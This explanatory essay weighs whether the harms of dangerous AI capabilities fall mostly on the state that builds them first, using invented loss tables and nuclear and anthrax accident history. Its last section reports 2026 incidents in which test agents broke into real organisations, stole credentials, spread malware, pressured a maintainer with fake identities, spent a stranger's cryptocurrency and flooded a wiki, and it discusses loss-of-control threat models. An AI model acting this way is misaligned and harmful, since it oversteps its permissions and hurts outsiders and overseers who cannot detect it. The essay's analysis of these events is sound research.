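# Whether the risks of a dangerous AI capability fall most on the state that develops it first

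## What it means for a risk to fall on the first developer

Companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, are competing to build artificial intelligence (AI) systems more capable than any before. Some of these capabilities could cause large-scale harm, and strategists disagree about who would suffer most. Some think it would be the first state to develop a dangerous capability, because accidents would happen in its laboratories, thieves would target its secrets, rivals would have a reason to attack it, and its government would gain new power over its citizens. Others expect the states that come second to suffer most. Still others think a system nobody controls would harm everyone, whoever built it.

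On 14 September 2026, US President Donald Trump posted on social media, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Homeland Security News Wire, *Trump on AI*). The same day, the Chinese state-linked newspaper Global Times argued that a "winner" cannot escape safety risks (*US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). The tone has since softened. On 20 November, Trump said that he and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" (jacquesthibs 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*).

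Taken literally, the two September statements do not contradict each other, since a winner can suffer harm and still come out ahead. Whether either side is wrong depends on what it means for a risk to fall on a state. The phrase has at least three meanings, and each needs different evidence.

### Capabilities, harms and risk

A dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that could cause mass harm, such as finding and exploiting software flaws unaided or helping to design a pathogen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, in specific conditions. Whether a capability hurts anyone depends on how people, or the system itself, use it. For example, the American company OpenAI said on 1 September 2026 that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's threshold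 for critical cybersecurity capability. In Global Times' summary, this means the model could open new pathways to severe harm if people misuse it or control it too loosely.

Many such capabilities are dual-use, meaning they serve ordinary or defensive purposes as well as attack. *Converging Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) notes that a system that helps a researcher analyse a biological dataset may also make harmful experiments easier, and that a system that helps defenders find weak points in software may help attackers exploit them faster. Dual use complicates any claim about who bears the risk, because the first state to have a tool for finding software flaws can use it to repair its own software before anyone else has the tool.

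Harm can take the form of misuse, an accident or loss of control. Misuse is harm that people cause on purpose with a system that obeys them. An accident is unintended harm, from a faulty system or careless handling, that people can still contain. Loss of control is harm from an AI system that acts against its operators' intentions and that nobody can stop or correct in time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a similar distinction between accidents and loss of control. It treats everyday misbehaviour as a reliability problem and reserves "loss of control" for scenarios in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

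Risk is a wider notion than harm, because it takes in harm that may never happen. The Federation of American Scientists adopts a formula that American security agencies commonly use:

Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat covers the actors who could cause harm, along with their intentions and capabilities. Vulnerability covers the weaknesses that let a threat through, and consequence covers the damage that follows. The terms need to be considered together. Vaccination, for example, made populations far less vulnerable to polio, so the overall risk fell sharply even though the virus survived. The federation warns that the formula is only a rule of thumb, because attackers adapt to defences and the damage from one event can provoke the next.

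The state that develops a dangerous capability first need not suffer most from it. A new capability adds to the threat, possibly in many countries at once, but the harm to each country depends partly on how vulnerable it is. NotPetya, malware that struck in 2017, spread by itself far beyond its original target and did damage that one estimate puts at more than $10 billion. An AI-built worm or pathogen could do the same, and a country with poorly maintained networks or a weak health service might lose more from it than the country that produced it.

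### Who builds, who holds, who suffers

The first developer is the state where a government or company first builds a capability. A follower is a state that builds it later, and the lead is the time between the first developer building it and the next state building it. Possessing a capability means having a working copy of the system and being able to run it. Deploying it means putting it into operational use.

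A state that develops a capability first may have it to itself for almost no time. A follower can steal the model, or download it if the company has published the trained parameters. It can also partly catch up through distillation, which means training a weaker model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) mentions accusations that competitors have distilled models through the regular interface that AI companies offer to customers, and it lists distillation among the ways to lose a substantial part of a lead.

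A capability can also cause harm before it is deployed. Anthropic, another American AI company, said on 9 September 2026 that it had identified four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' real computer systems, according to Global Times. The incidents arose from the company's cybersecurity tests rather than from a customer's use of the product.

Deployment still matters considerably for loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for losing control of an AI system: the system must be capable of undermining human control, it must have a propensity to do so, and people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity. Opportunity depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what channels the AI can reach and what it is permitted to do. An AI system with access to cloud computing could create new computing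 resources or copy its parameters elsewhere, while a customer-service chatbot could not. So a first developer that keeps its model in a well-guarded laboratory may face less danger from it than a follower that connects a copy to its power grid.

"The state" also covers several parties with different interests. In the United States, private companies build the leading systems, while, as the Federation of American Scientists points out, government is largely responsible for responding to crises and answering to the public. The people who get hurt may belong to neither. The federation expects the harm from AI failures to fall unevenly and considers civilians particularly vulnerable. A loss to a state is best counted as a loss to the people and institutions in its territory, whoever among them caused it. By this measure, a government that uses a new surveillance tool against its own citizens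 inflicts a loss on the first developer, even though the rulers gain. A company's profits benefit the state only to the extent that they exceed what others in the territory lose as a result.

### Three readings of the claim

On the *timing* reading, harm appears first in the leading state. This is the most modest reading and the easiest to check, since it concerns only when and where harm occurs. One would expect this pattern because nobody can have an accident with a system that does not exist yet. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab told Mint, in *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026), that American progress is faster and nearer the frontier, so people at American laboratories "may see more dangerous things" than their Chinese counterparts. However, people can see a danger early without being harmed by it, and the country harmed first may suffer little and give others a useful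 warning.

The *share* reading makes a stronger claim, that the first developer bears more expected harm than any other state. People who warn against racing often sound as if they mean this, but they usually mean something weaker. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), claims only equal danger when it warns that countries in a hurry risk "endangering themselves just as much as their opponents". *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) makes a similar argument about catastrophic failures of advanced AI. The risk is non-excludable, meaning that nobody is exempt from it, and a winner who got there through haste faces the same risks as any other actor. If this is right, catastrophic risk does not support the share reading. The *Global Times* subheading makes an even weaker claim, because a winner who cannot escape the risks may still bear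 the smallest share of them.

On the *net* reading, the first developer would have been better off second. This reading counts the commercial, military and defensive benefits of leading. Trump's slogan flatly contradicts it but does not address the other two readings. The net reading is also the hardest to test, because it compares what happened to a state with what would have happened if that state had been in another position.

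Let *L*(first) be the first developer's total expected loss, and *B* the benefit it gets from being first. The share reading is that *L*(first) > *L*(other) for every other state. The net reading is that *L*(first) − *B* > *L*(second), where *L*(second) is what the same state would have lost as a follower.

### An invented example

Suppose there are three states of equal size: a first developer, a rival that follows it, and a bystander that builds nothing. The figures below are invented. Each is an expected loss, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. An entry of 10 could therefore mean a 1 in 10 chance of losing 100 or a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 10,000.

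| Source of loss | First developer | Rival | Bystander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Attack by rivals | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Deliberate use | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Loss of control | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 19 | 18 | 14 |

The risks fall where most people would expect. Accidents happen mostly where people build and test the system. Rivals may use sabotage or war to stop the leader, which also does some harm to the attacker. Deliberate use mainly hurts states other than the one using the capability, with a small risk of abuse of power at home. A system out of control harms everyone alike.

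On the share reading, "most" means the largest single portion. With these numbers that reading holds narrowly, since the first developer bears 19 of the 51 units of loss, or 37 per cent, and the next largest portion is 18. Adding a second bystander like the first would raise the bystanders' joint loss to 28, more than the first developer's.

Now suppose being first brings a benefit of 5, which reduces the first developer's net loss to 14. If it would have lost 18 in second place, as the rival does, then it did better by leading, even though it bore more of the risks than anyone else. The net reading therefore fails by 4.

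Neither result is robust. The next table gives the value at which each entry, changed alone, would reverse it.

| Entry | Value in the example | Share reading fails if it is | Net reading holds if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents, first developer | 6 | below 5 | above 10 |
| Accidents, rival | 1 | above 2 | no possible value |
| Attack by rivals, first developer | 2 | below 1 | above 6 |
| Deliberate use, first developer | 1 | no possible value | above 5 |
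| Deliberate use, rival | 6 | above 7 | below 2 |
| Loss of control, rival only | 10 | above 11 | below 6 |
| Loss of control, equal for all | 10 | no possible value | no possible value |
| Benefit of being first | 5 | no effect | below 1 |

A slightly better safety record in the leading state, or a slightly worse one in the follower, would overturn the share reading. A worse record in the follower is quite plausible if CNAS is right that the danger lies in the perception of a race. If everyone rushes to deploy unsafe systems, the follower has accidents of its own, and its entry of 1 is too low. Overturning the net reading would take larger changes, such as accidents that do nearly twice as much harm to the leader, or a leader that hardly uses its capability against anyone.

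The largest numbers in the table, those for loss of control, do no work in either comparison as long as they are equal. Set them all to zero and the totals are 9, 8 and 4; set them all to 100 and the totals are 109, 108 and 104. The first developer leads by one unit each time, though in the latter case a difference of less than one per cent would hardly matter to anyone making policy. (Models of technology races build on this contrast between private harm, which falls only on the state whose system failed, and shared harm, which falls on all.)

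Equal losses within the row do not settle who ought to be first. The net reading compares a world in which a given state leads with one in which its rival does, and the chance of losing control may differ between them. Suppose a more careful rival would have cut everyone's expected loss from an uncontrolled system from 10 to 5. The first developer would then have lost 13 by coming second, less than the 14 it lost by leading, and the net reading would hold. A more reckless rival would push the result the other way, and advocates of racing tend to have that case in mind.

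Loss of control can also change the net reading by lowering the expected benefit of being first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a decisive advantage, a superiority large enough for its holder to overcome all rivals, requires someone to stay in control of the leading systems. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) add that a superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive work, might escape and end up at the top of the international order itself, in which case no state would get the prize. In the example, the benefit of 5 could be a prize of 10 with an even chance of staying in control. If that chance fell below one in ten, the expected benefit would fall below 1 and the first developer would have been better off second, even if the harm from loss of control were spread evenly.

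None of this settles whether a state should race. Rendall and colleagues list loss of control, being overtaken by a rival and setting off a war among the dangers of racing, and a state can face all three without ever coming first. The readings also leave out the possibility that nobody builds the capability. With the invented figures, all three states would prefer that outcome, because each would lose nothing.

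Real entries in such a table could come from accidents, theft and leaks, attack by rivals, deliberate use at home and abroad, and loss of control. Accidents have the longest record, in the last century's nuclear and biological laboratories.

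## Who was harmed by nuclear and biological accidents

The argument that accidents harm the first developer's own population most has three premises: people understand a technology least when they have just built it, the first developer handles it more than anyone else, and most victims of an accident live or work nearby.

### Why new technologies fail

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, put the first premise to the American military in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018). He argues that technological superiority is not the same as security, because superior weapons do not prevent mistakes, even if they deter attacks. New military technologies are complex and opaque, and they interact in unfamiliar ways. Danzig therefore expects accidents, sabotage and emergent effects, meaning undesigned behaviour that arises when many parts interact. He calls all of this loss of control, including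 accidents that people can still contain.

Danzig thinks other states will copy a new technology soon after it appears, and that they will probably care less about safety and spend less on it. Pathogens, computer viruses or radiation that escape from their facilities could then hurt Americans too. This gives the United States a reason to regret that anyone built the technology, but Danzig does not claim that the leader suffers more than its rivals. His argument suggests that many of the accidents would start outside the United States, and it does not show that Americans would bear the largest share of the harm.

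Some accidents may be unavoidable however careful people are. The American sociologist Charles Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal*, traces them to two properties of a system. A system is complex if its parts affect each other in ways its designers and operators cannot fully foresee. For example, a chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage of a process to warm another, so a fault in the first stage can cause an unexpected problem in the second. A system is tightly coupled if each step follows quickly on the last and nobody can easily pause the process or improvise a replacement part. In a system with both properties, a few small failures can combine unexpectedly and spread before the operators understand what is happening.

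Perrow developed the theory after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Four things went wrong. The operators could easily have dealt with any one of the four failures alone, but together the failures melted more than half of the reactor core. Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because they follow from the design of the system, even if they are rare. He puts nuclear weapons and work with DNA in the same category as nuclear power plants.

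The theory supports the first premise only in part. Perrow observes that people have made almost all such systems simpler or looser over time, so the earliest users probably face the most danger. But a follower that builds a similar system takes on the same complexity. Perrow also thinks pressure to produce makes small failures more frequent, and a state trying to catch up is presumably under a lot of it. Experience may also help less than one would hope. Perrow cites the political scientist Scott Sagan, who studied accidents and near misses in the American nuclear forces and found that the organisations involved often failed to learn from them.

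*International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) describes a "break-in period" when a new technology is especially dangerous, and argues that rivalry can lead states to deploy it before that period ends. Paul Scharre had the same pressure in mind when he warned racing countries, in the CNAS essay *Killer Apps*, against endangering themselves. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he argued that military spending on AI was too small to count as an arms race, but still expected the perception of a race to make states cut corners on testing. Both leaders and followers can feel this pressure. Scharre is not advising countries to adopt AI later than their rivals, since he expects early adopters to gain a great deal, mainly from higher productivity.

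### Seven cases

The long record of nuclear and biological weapons programmes provides a way to check the premises. Much of the harm came from weapons tests. Governments exploded the bombs on purpose but did not intend the fallout to make anyone ill, so those illnesses count as accidental harm, unlike the harm from the bombing of Hiroshima.

| Case | Developer | First or follower | People exposed | Known harm |
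|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada tests, 1951–1962 | United States | First | Americans across the country | An estimated 11,300 to 212,000 thyroid cancers |
| Castle Bravo, 1954 | United States | First | Marshall Islanders and Japanese fishermen | Radiation sickness in 23 fishermen, one of whom died; 30 thyroid cancers among 3,709 islanders, from all causes |
| Semipalatinsk tests, 1949–1962 | Soviet Union | Follower | Villagers in Kazakhstan | No agreed count |
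| Kyshtym explosion, 1957 | Soviet Union | Follower | Workers and villagers in the Urals | About 10,000 people moved from their homes; no agreed count of deaths |
| Sverdlovsk anthrax release, 1979 | Soviet Union | One of three producers; the other two had stopped | People downwind of a military plant | At least 66 deaths |
| British tests, 1952–1958 | United Kingdom | Follower | Aboriginal Australians, Pacific islanders and servicemen | No agreed count |
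| French tests in Polynesia, 1966–1974 | France | Follower | French Polynesians | 2.3 per cent of lifetime thyroid cancer risk, in models |

The Nevada figure is the largest in the table and one of the least certain. It comes from a 1997 assessment by the US National Cancer Institute, which the Los Angeles Times (2003) reported. According to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Summary of the National Cancer Institute Report*, the institute estimated people's exposure to radioactive iodine from individual tests and the dose their thyroid glands received. Americans took in most of the iodine by drinking fresh milk.

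Nobody has counted the cancers themselves. In CancerNetwork's *Children Run Greatest Cancer Risk*, the institute's director, Richard Klausner, said that Americans who were children during the tests would develop some 500,000 thyroid cancers in any case. The estimate would add 2 to 42 per cent to that number. The institute looked for higher cancer rates where average exposure had been high and found no pattern, which may be a reason to doubt the upper end of the range.

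Thyroid cancer is also seldom fatal. CancerNetwork gave estimates of 16,100 new cases and 1,230 deaths in the United States for 1997. If the same ratio applied to the cancers from the Nevada tests, they would have caused roughly 900 to 16,000 deaths. Even the lower figure is many times the known death toll at Sverdlovsk.

Castle Bravo, an American test of a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, mostly hurt foreigners. The bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of the lithium in the fuel would be inert. Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018) says the fallout exposed more than 600 people. They included the crew of a Japanese trawler, the Lucky Dragon No. 5, which was fishing 160 kilometres away. *Management Considerations for Tooth Extraction in a 70-Year-Old Survivor*,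 a medical case report on one of the crew, says another crew member died of multiple organ failure 207 days later.

The figure for the islanders comes from *The Relationship of Thyroid Cancer with Radiation Exposure from Nuclear Weapon Testing*, by Takahashi, Schoemaker and colleagues (2007). Between 1993 and 1997 they examined 60 per cent of the surviving Marshallese people born before the test. Some of the 30 cancers would have occurred without the fallout, and the count excludes anyone who had died of cancer in the previous four decades.

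The evidence on the Soviet nuclear cases is thinner. More than 100 bombs exploded in the atmosphere at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan. *Thyroid doses estimated for a cohort of people exposed to fallout* describes a joint Kazakh and American study that began only in 1998 and used ultrasound to look for thyroid nodules in 2,994 people who had lived near the site. Such a sample can show whether radiation raised the risk of disease, but it does not give the total number of cases in the region. At Kyshtym, a tank of radioactive waste exploded after its cooling system failed, and the Soviet government concealed the accident for three decades.

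For the French tests, *Assessment of Differentiated Thyroid Carcinomas in French Polynesia After Atmospheric Nuclear Tests* compared 395 people who had thyroid cancer with 555 who did not, and found no clear link between the disease and radiation dose. Britain exploded twelve nuclear devices in Australia and nine more in the Pacific, and the number of people these tests made ill is still disputed.

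This makes it hard to rank the countries by harm. The United States has the largest number in the table partly because Congress ordered officials to work out the doses. A country whose government hides accidents and keeps poor medical records will look safer than it was.

### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

Sverdlovsk is the best documented of the Soviet cases, although the KGB confiscated the hospital records. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, workers at a military anthrax plant removed a clogged exhaust filter and did not replace it, and the machines then ran for several hours. The wind carried spores south. The Soviet government blamed the outbreak on contaminated meat.

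*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) showed that the spores had spread through the air. Meselson's team interviewed survivors and relatives of the dead to find out where each victim had been in early April 1979. Of the 66 patients they could place on a map, 60 had been in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, from the military plant to the southern edge of the city. The strip ran parallel to the wind on 2 April, and sheep and cattle died further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

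This case is barely consistent with the third premise. The victims were nearby, but most were not the people who ran the programme. Wind direction mattered more than distance. The plant stood in a military compound next to an army base, and the two housed about 15,000 people. Ten of those residents are on the government's list of the dead, which is fewer than one in a thousand. At a ceramics factory further downwind, 1 to 2 per cent of the workers fell ill. The comparison is rough, since Meselson and colleagues conducted no interviews in the compound that contained the plant.

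If the wind had blown towards Sverdlovsk and its 1.2 million inhabitants had fallen ill at the same rate as people at the factory, there would have been 12,000 to 24,000 cases, more than a hundred times the number on record. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, told PBS Frontline that such a wind could have killed hundreds of thousands, which seems too high.

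Past casualties are a poor guide to risk when luck plays so large a part. Perrow's example is the 1984 toxic gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. The US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly. None was, because conditions such as the wind or the number of people nearby happened to be different. Nuclear weapons have a similar record. *A Perfect Record* (2015), from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that no nuclear warhead has ever detonated by accident. A single accidental detonation would change every comparison between the nuclear powers.

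### Followers in a hurry

The countries that built nuclear weapons after the United States do not seem to have had fewer accidents, which is evidence against the idea that being first made accidents likely. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States and then exploded about as many devices in the atmosphere at Semipalatinsk as the Americans did in New Mexico and Nevada. The Kyshtym explosion happened at a plutonium works that the Soviet government had built in haste to end the American monopoly. Eleven days later, a reactor at Windscale in England, which Britain had built to make plutonium for its own bombs, caught fire and spread radioactive iodine over the surrounding farmland. An article in Foreign Affairs (2023) similarly argues that China's desire to hasten progress has invited disaster before.

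The dates also weaken the case that the United States suffered because it was first. *Reconstruction of fallout deposition from U.S. atmospheric nuclear tests* (Philippe, Alzner and colleagues, 2026) counts 101 atmospheric tests in the continental United States between 1945 and 1962. Only one, the Trinity test in New Mexico in July 1945, took place while only the United States had the bomb. The other 100 began in 1951, when the Soviet Union also had the bomb. The Americans who drank contaminated milk in the 1950s were victims of a contest between two nuclear powers, and they might well have suffered as much if their country had come second. So on the net reading, the Nevada cancers do not count for much against being first.

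The record of accidents with finished weapons looks similar. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (2023), Schlosser, a journalist who has investigated nuclear accidents, says official sources list 32 "Broken Arrows", the Pentagon's term for serious accidents with American nuclear weapons. They range from fires to the unauthorised release of a bomb. All 32 happened between about 1950 and 1980. Schlosser warns that the list omits many close calls, but the absence of any official case since then fits the idea of a break-in period. However, that period lasted about thirty years and the United States had a nuclear monopoly for only four, so a follower that started a few years late would have gone through most of it at the same time as the leader.

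Biological weapons fit the argument even less well. Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016) explain in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all produced anthrax spores on a large scale. The Americans and the British stopped in the 1960s, while the Soviet programme continued in secret for at least another twenty years. The technology was no longer new by the time of the 1979 Sverdlovsk accident, which was caused by a missing filter that any inspection would have caught. Perrow would probably not call this a normal accident, since he keeps that term for unforeseeable combinations of failures. The Soviet Union had the accident because it kept making anthrax after the United States and Britain had stopped.

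However, that one case supports only tentative conclusions. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* describes Sverdlovsk as the only well-documented accident in a state biological weapons programme since an international treaty banned such programmes in 1975. Other reported accidents are allegations, such as a claim that a laboratory-made virus caused a small outbreak in the Russian town of Oblivskaya in 1999.

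The evidence is better for the first premise than for the second. Castle Bravo shows that the designers of a new weapon can misjudge it badly, and the list of Broken Arrows suggests that people eventually learn to handle weapons more safely. But a first developer handles a technology more than others only while its lead lasts. After that, the number of accidents each state has probably depends on how much it does with the technology and how careful it is.

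### Danger moved elsewhere

States can also choose where the danger falls. The United States tested its largest bombs in the Marshall Islands, which it administered on behalf of the United Nations. Britain tested in Australia and on Pacific islands. France began testing in the Algerian desert and moved to Polynesia after Algeria became independent. The Soviet government chose the Kazakh steppe, far from Moscow. The people most exposed had little say in any of these decisions.

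Accidents with finished weapons also affected other countries. In 1966 an American bomber broke up over the Spanish village of Palomares, and in 1968 another crashed near Thule in Greenland. Both accidents scattered plutonium from the hydrogen bombs on board. The United States, which had developed nuclear weapons first, put Spain and Greenland at risk by flying armed bombers abroad to keep them within reach of the Soviet Union.

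How much of this harm counts as harm to the developer depends on whose territory it was, and when. Semipalatinsk was in the Soviet Union during the tests, so the losses there were Soviet losses, but since 1991 the survivors have been citizens of independent Kazakhstan, which has to look after them. The Marshall Islands were under American control in 1954 but were not part of the United States, and they are now a separate state. Counting the islanders as Americans would make the first developer's share of the harm look larger, even though the American government had exposed them, rather than its own voters, to the danger.

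Fallout may well have caused more cases of cancer in the United States than in the Marshall Islands and Japan put together, because a small dose spread over a large population can cause many cases. But an individual fisherman or islander near Bikini ran a far greater risk than an individual American. CDC estimates that fallout gave the average American a bone marrow dose of about 2 milligrays (the gray is the unit of absorbed radiation energy). The crew of the Lucky Dragon received 1,700 to 6,900 milligrays, roughly a thousand times as much or more.

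Perrow calls part of this the socialisation of risk, meaning that organisations have less reason to prevent accidents when the general public bears the losses. He applies the idea to companies and insurers, but it fits governments just as well. A state has less motive to be careful if most of the harm from its accidents falls on a distant island than if it suffers all the harm itself. The number of accidents may then rise, though fewer of them will hurt the people in charge.

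However, a state can move only some of the danger elsewhere. Philippe and colleagues modeled how particles travel through the air, using detailed reconstructions of the weather at the time, and found that fallout from Trinity had reached 46 states within ten days. The heaviest contamination was at the test site, but some fallout landed on material that mills in Indiana and Iowa used to make packaging for X-ray film. A leading state may also accept harm to its own citizens to save time. In 1951, the United States chose to move much of its testing home because the Pacific was too far away for quick and frequent tests.

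### Software without a fixed site

Danzig told Breaking Defense that nuclear weapons were easy to contain compared with AI, because a bomb cannot copy itself or change the code that controls it. A bomb also explodes in one place, and the premise that accidents mostly hurt people nearby depends heavily on this. The premise does not carry over to software, because a faulty program can do damage wherever it reaches a vulnerable computer, even on another continent.

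Who suffers then depends on who uses the software and whose systems it can reach. The country that built it may well be its heaviest user at first, and many of the failures would then occur there. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces several military accidents to decisions procurement officials and contractors made during software development, and argues that these decisions set the operators up to fail. The victims can also be people other than the operators. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the computer of an American Patriot missile system misidentified a British jet as a hostile target, and the missile killed both crew members. Another Patriot unit later killed a US Navy pilot.

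Soviet engineers had to build their own reactors and waste tanks, so the faults in them were their own, but a state that copies an AI model gets its hidden faults along with its abilities, and may lack the experience to recognise them. The same failure could then occur in several countries at once, and the first developer would be no more likely to be harmed than the others. When Jason Matheny was director of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, he wanted his staff to consider before launching a programme whether they would regret having developed the technology if someone leaked, stole or copied it.

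Unlike fallout, software can sometimes be stopped by its makers after release. Danzig recommends built-in off switches like the one in Stuxnet, malware that damaged equipment in Iran's nuclear programme and that its developers set to shut down after a certain time. The first developer of a dangerous program is in the best position to install such a switch, and would benefit from it unless the program bypassed it. A follower with its own copy might remove the switch.

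A developer also does not need a remote atoll to test software. It can use computers that are cut off from the internet, which is much cheaper and puts no islanders at risk. But a single wrong setting can connect those computers to the internet, as AI companies discovered in 2026, whereas a bomb test in the Pacific stayed thousands of kilometres from American cities even when its designers had miscalculated.

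## Whose systems the AI incidents of 2026 reached

In 2026, four American companies acknowledged that their AI agents had entered real computer systems without permission. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by itself, for instance by writing programs and visiting websites. The companies were mostly training or testing the agents at the time, and had not told them to attack the organisations they reached. As far as anyone knows, people could still contain the damage, so these were accidents rather than loss of control.

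The AI incidents of 2026 are the best evidence so far on whether software accidents mainly hurt the country that built the software. Deliberate misuse, such as using Anthropic's Claude models for espionage, is a separate matter.

### Hugging Face and OpenAI's own network

The most serious known case harmed two American companies, one of which had built the agents. In July, OpenAI was testing several models on very difficult hacking problems, and some of the agents looked for the answers on the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Roughly 700 agents were involved, and they ran code on 41 production servers, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they took credentials and a limited amount of private data and copied some private test data into a public dataset,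 but none of this improved their scores.

The incidents also affected OpenAI's own research network. Heavy agent activity knocked out an internal software service on 4 July, and by 19 July agents had full administrator access to a research cluster. The company says its customers' data and its products were unaffected.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, began to contain it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI had more warning, because one of its teams saw some of the agents' behaviour in late May. But the people who dealt with the July outage did not grasp what it meant, and OpenAI connected its agents with the attack only on 20 July. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked.

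### Break-ins during outside tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found six in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. There were three victims, and Anthropic did not name them or their countries.

One of the models, Claude Opus 4.7, took credentials from a company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Another, Claude Mythos 5, published malware that ran on 15 real systems. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used the company's credentials to get further into its network. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic managed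 to contact two of the three victims before it published its account on 30 July, and neither had noticed anything.

The review had also missed a case in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another real system in January. The model altered settings and read personal information, according to OffSeq's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026). Anthropic found the case in August while collecting records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

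Meta and Google had similar accidents. A Meta model changed the internal systems of a company that Meta has not named. Google, Meta and Anthropic all traced their incidents to tests that someone had wrongly left connected to the internet. Meta's test and all four of Anthropic's involved the same outside firm, Irregular, so these five cases are not independent. They may be better evidence about Irregular's test environments than about American laboratories in general.

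Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to faults in the models, which had been told that they were in a simulation. It later revised that view, concluding that the models had tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real and had been reckless in pursuing their task. This affects who is at risk, because a copy of a model has the same faults as the original.

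The fault may become rarer as developers learn about it. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. This would fit a break-in period, though Anthropic warns that behaviour in a simulation may not carry over to the real world.

A follower or bystander can also cause such an accident by testing somebody else's model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave American models internet access so that its tests would be realistic, and counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs. The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that in one incident, Mythos 5 invented identities and used them to press a real software maintainer to accept malware. Anthropic found it very difficult to turn the model away from the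 attack, even by telling it that the people were real.

### Government websites, a German wiki and a stranger's wallet

Australia has no company at the frontier of AI. In June, OpenAI agents entered a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. No patient records were found among them, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026).

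The Australian government did not hear about the incident for almost three months. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public in late September and called it "obviously unacceptable". OpenAI apologised on 29 September. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the company accepted it should have told Australia promptly once it discovered the breaches. The government therefore heard late both because OpenAI did not notice the breaches at first and because it did not report them promptly once it had.

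AI agents also visited American government websites, with less effect. OpenAI's agents collected public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, and the company found no sign that they had compromised either. Transluce, a research laboratory, found that OpenAI agents had apparently tried and failed to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. It also found failed attempts on Library and Archives Canada but could not confidently attribute them to OpenAI. The French blog Idealogeek reports that Transluce found other failed attempts on a university library in New Mexico and on Australia's health and welfare institute.

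Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, where it ended up as spam. In a separate incident, an Anthropic model submitted forms to a government website that the company did not identify.

Some agents used other people's websites to talk to each other. Independent researchers found about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then acknowledged it had not publicly disclosed the episode. A researcher at the non-profit CivAI identified 18 more websites that agents had used between May and July. The Express Tribune (2026) compares this behaviour to spam rather than hacking.

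Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* describes four more incidents, all from June, that OpenAI disclosed in October. One agent bought something with a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet, having reasoned that the money was probably abandoned or would be stolen anyway. Another changed an organisation's internal system and downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data. A third took 24 years of data on hospital beds from a government website. The fourth connected to the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. OpenAI did not discover three of the four incidents until August or September.

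### The victims by country

The table covers cases where an agent entered a non-public system, took data without permission or spent someone else's money. Each row represents one victim, although some incidents affected more.

| Date in 2026 | Developer | Victim | Victim's country | Known damage | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Anthropic (US) | An organisation | Unknown | Personal information read, settings changed | Anthropic |
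| April–July | Anthropic (US) | A company | Unknown | Credentials and user data taken, records deleted | Anthropic |
| April–July | Anthropic (US) | A security company | Unknown | Credentials taken, database entered | Anthropic |
| April–July | Anthropic (US) | A company | Unknown | Application entered | Anthropic |
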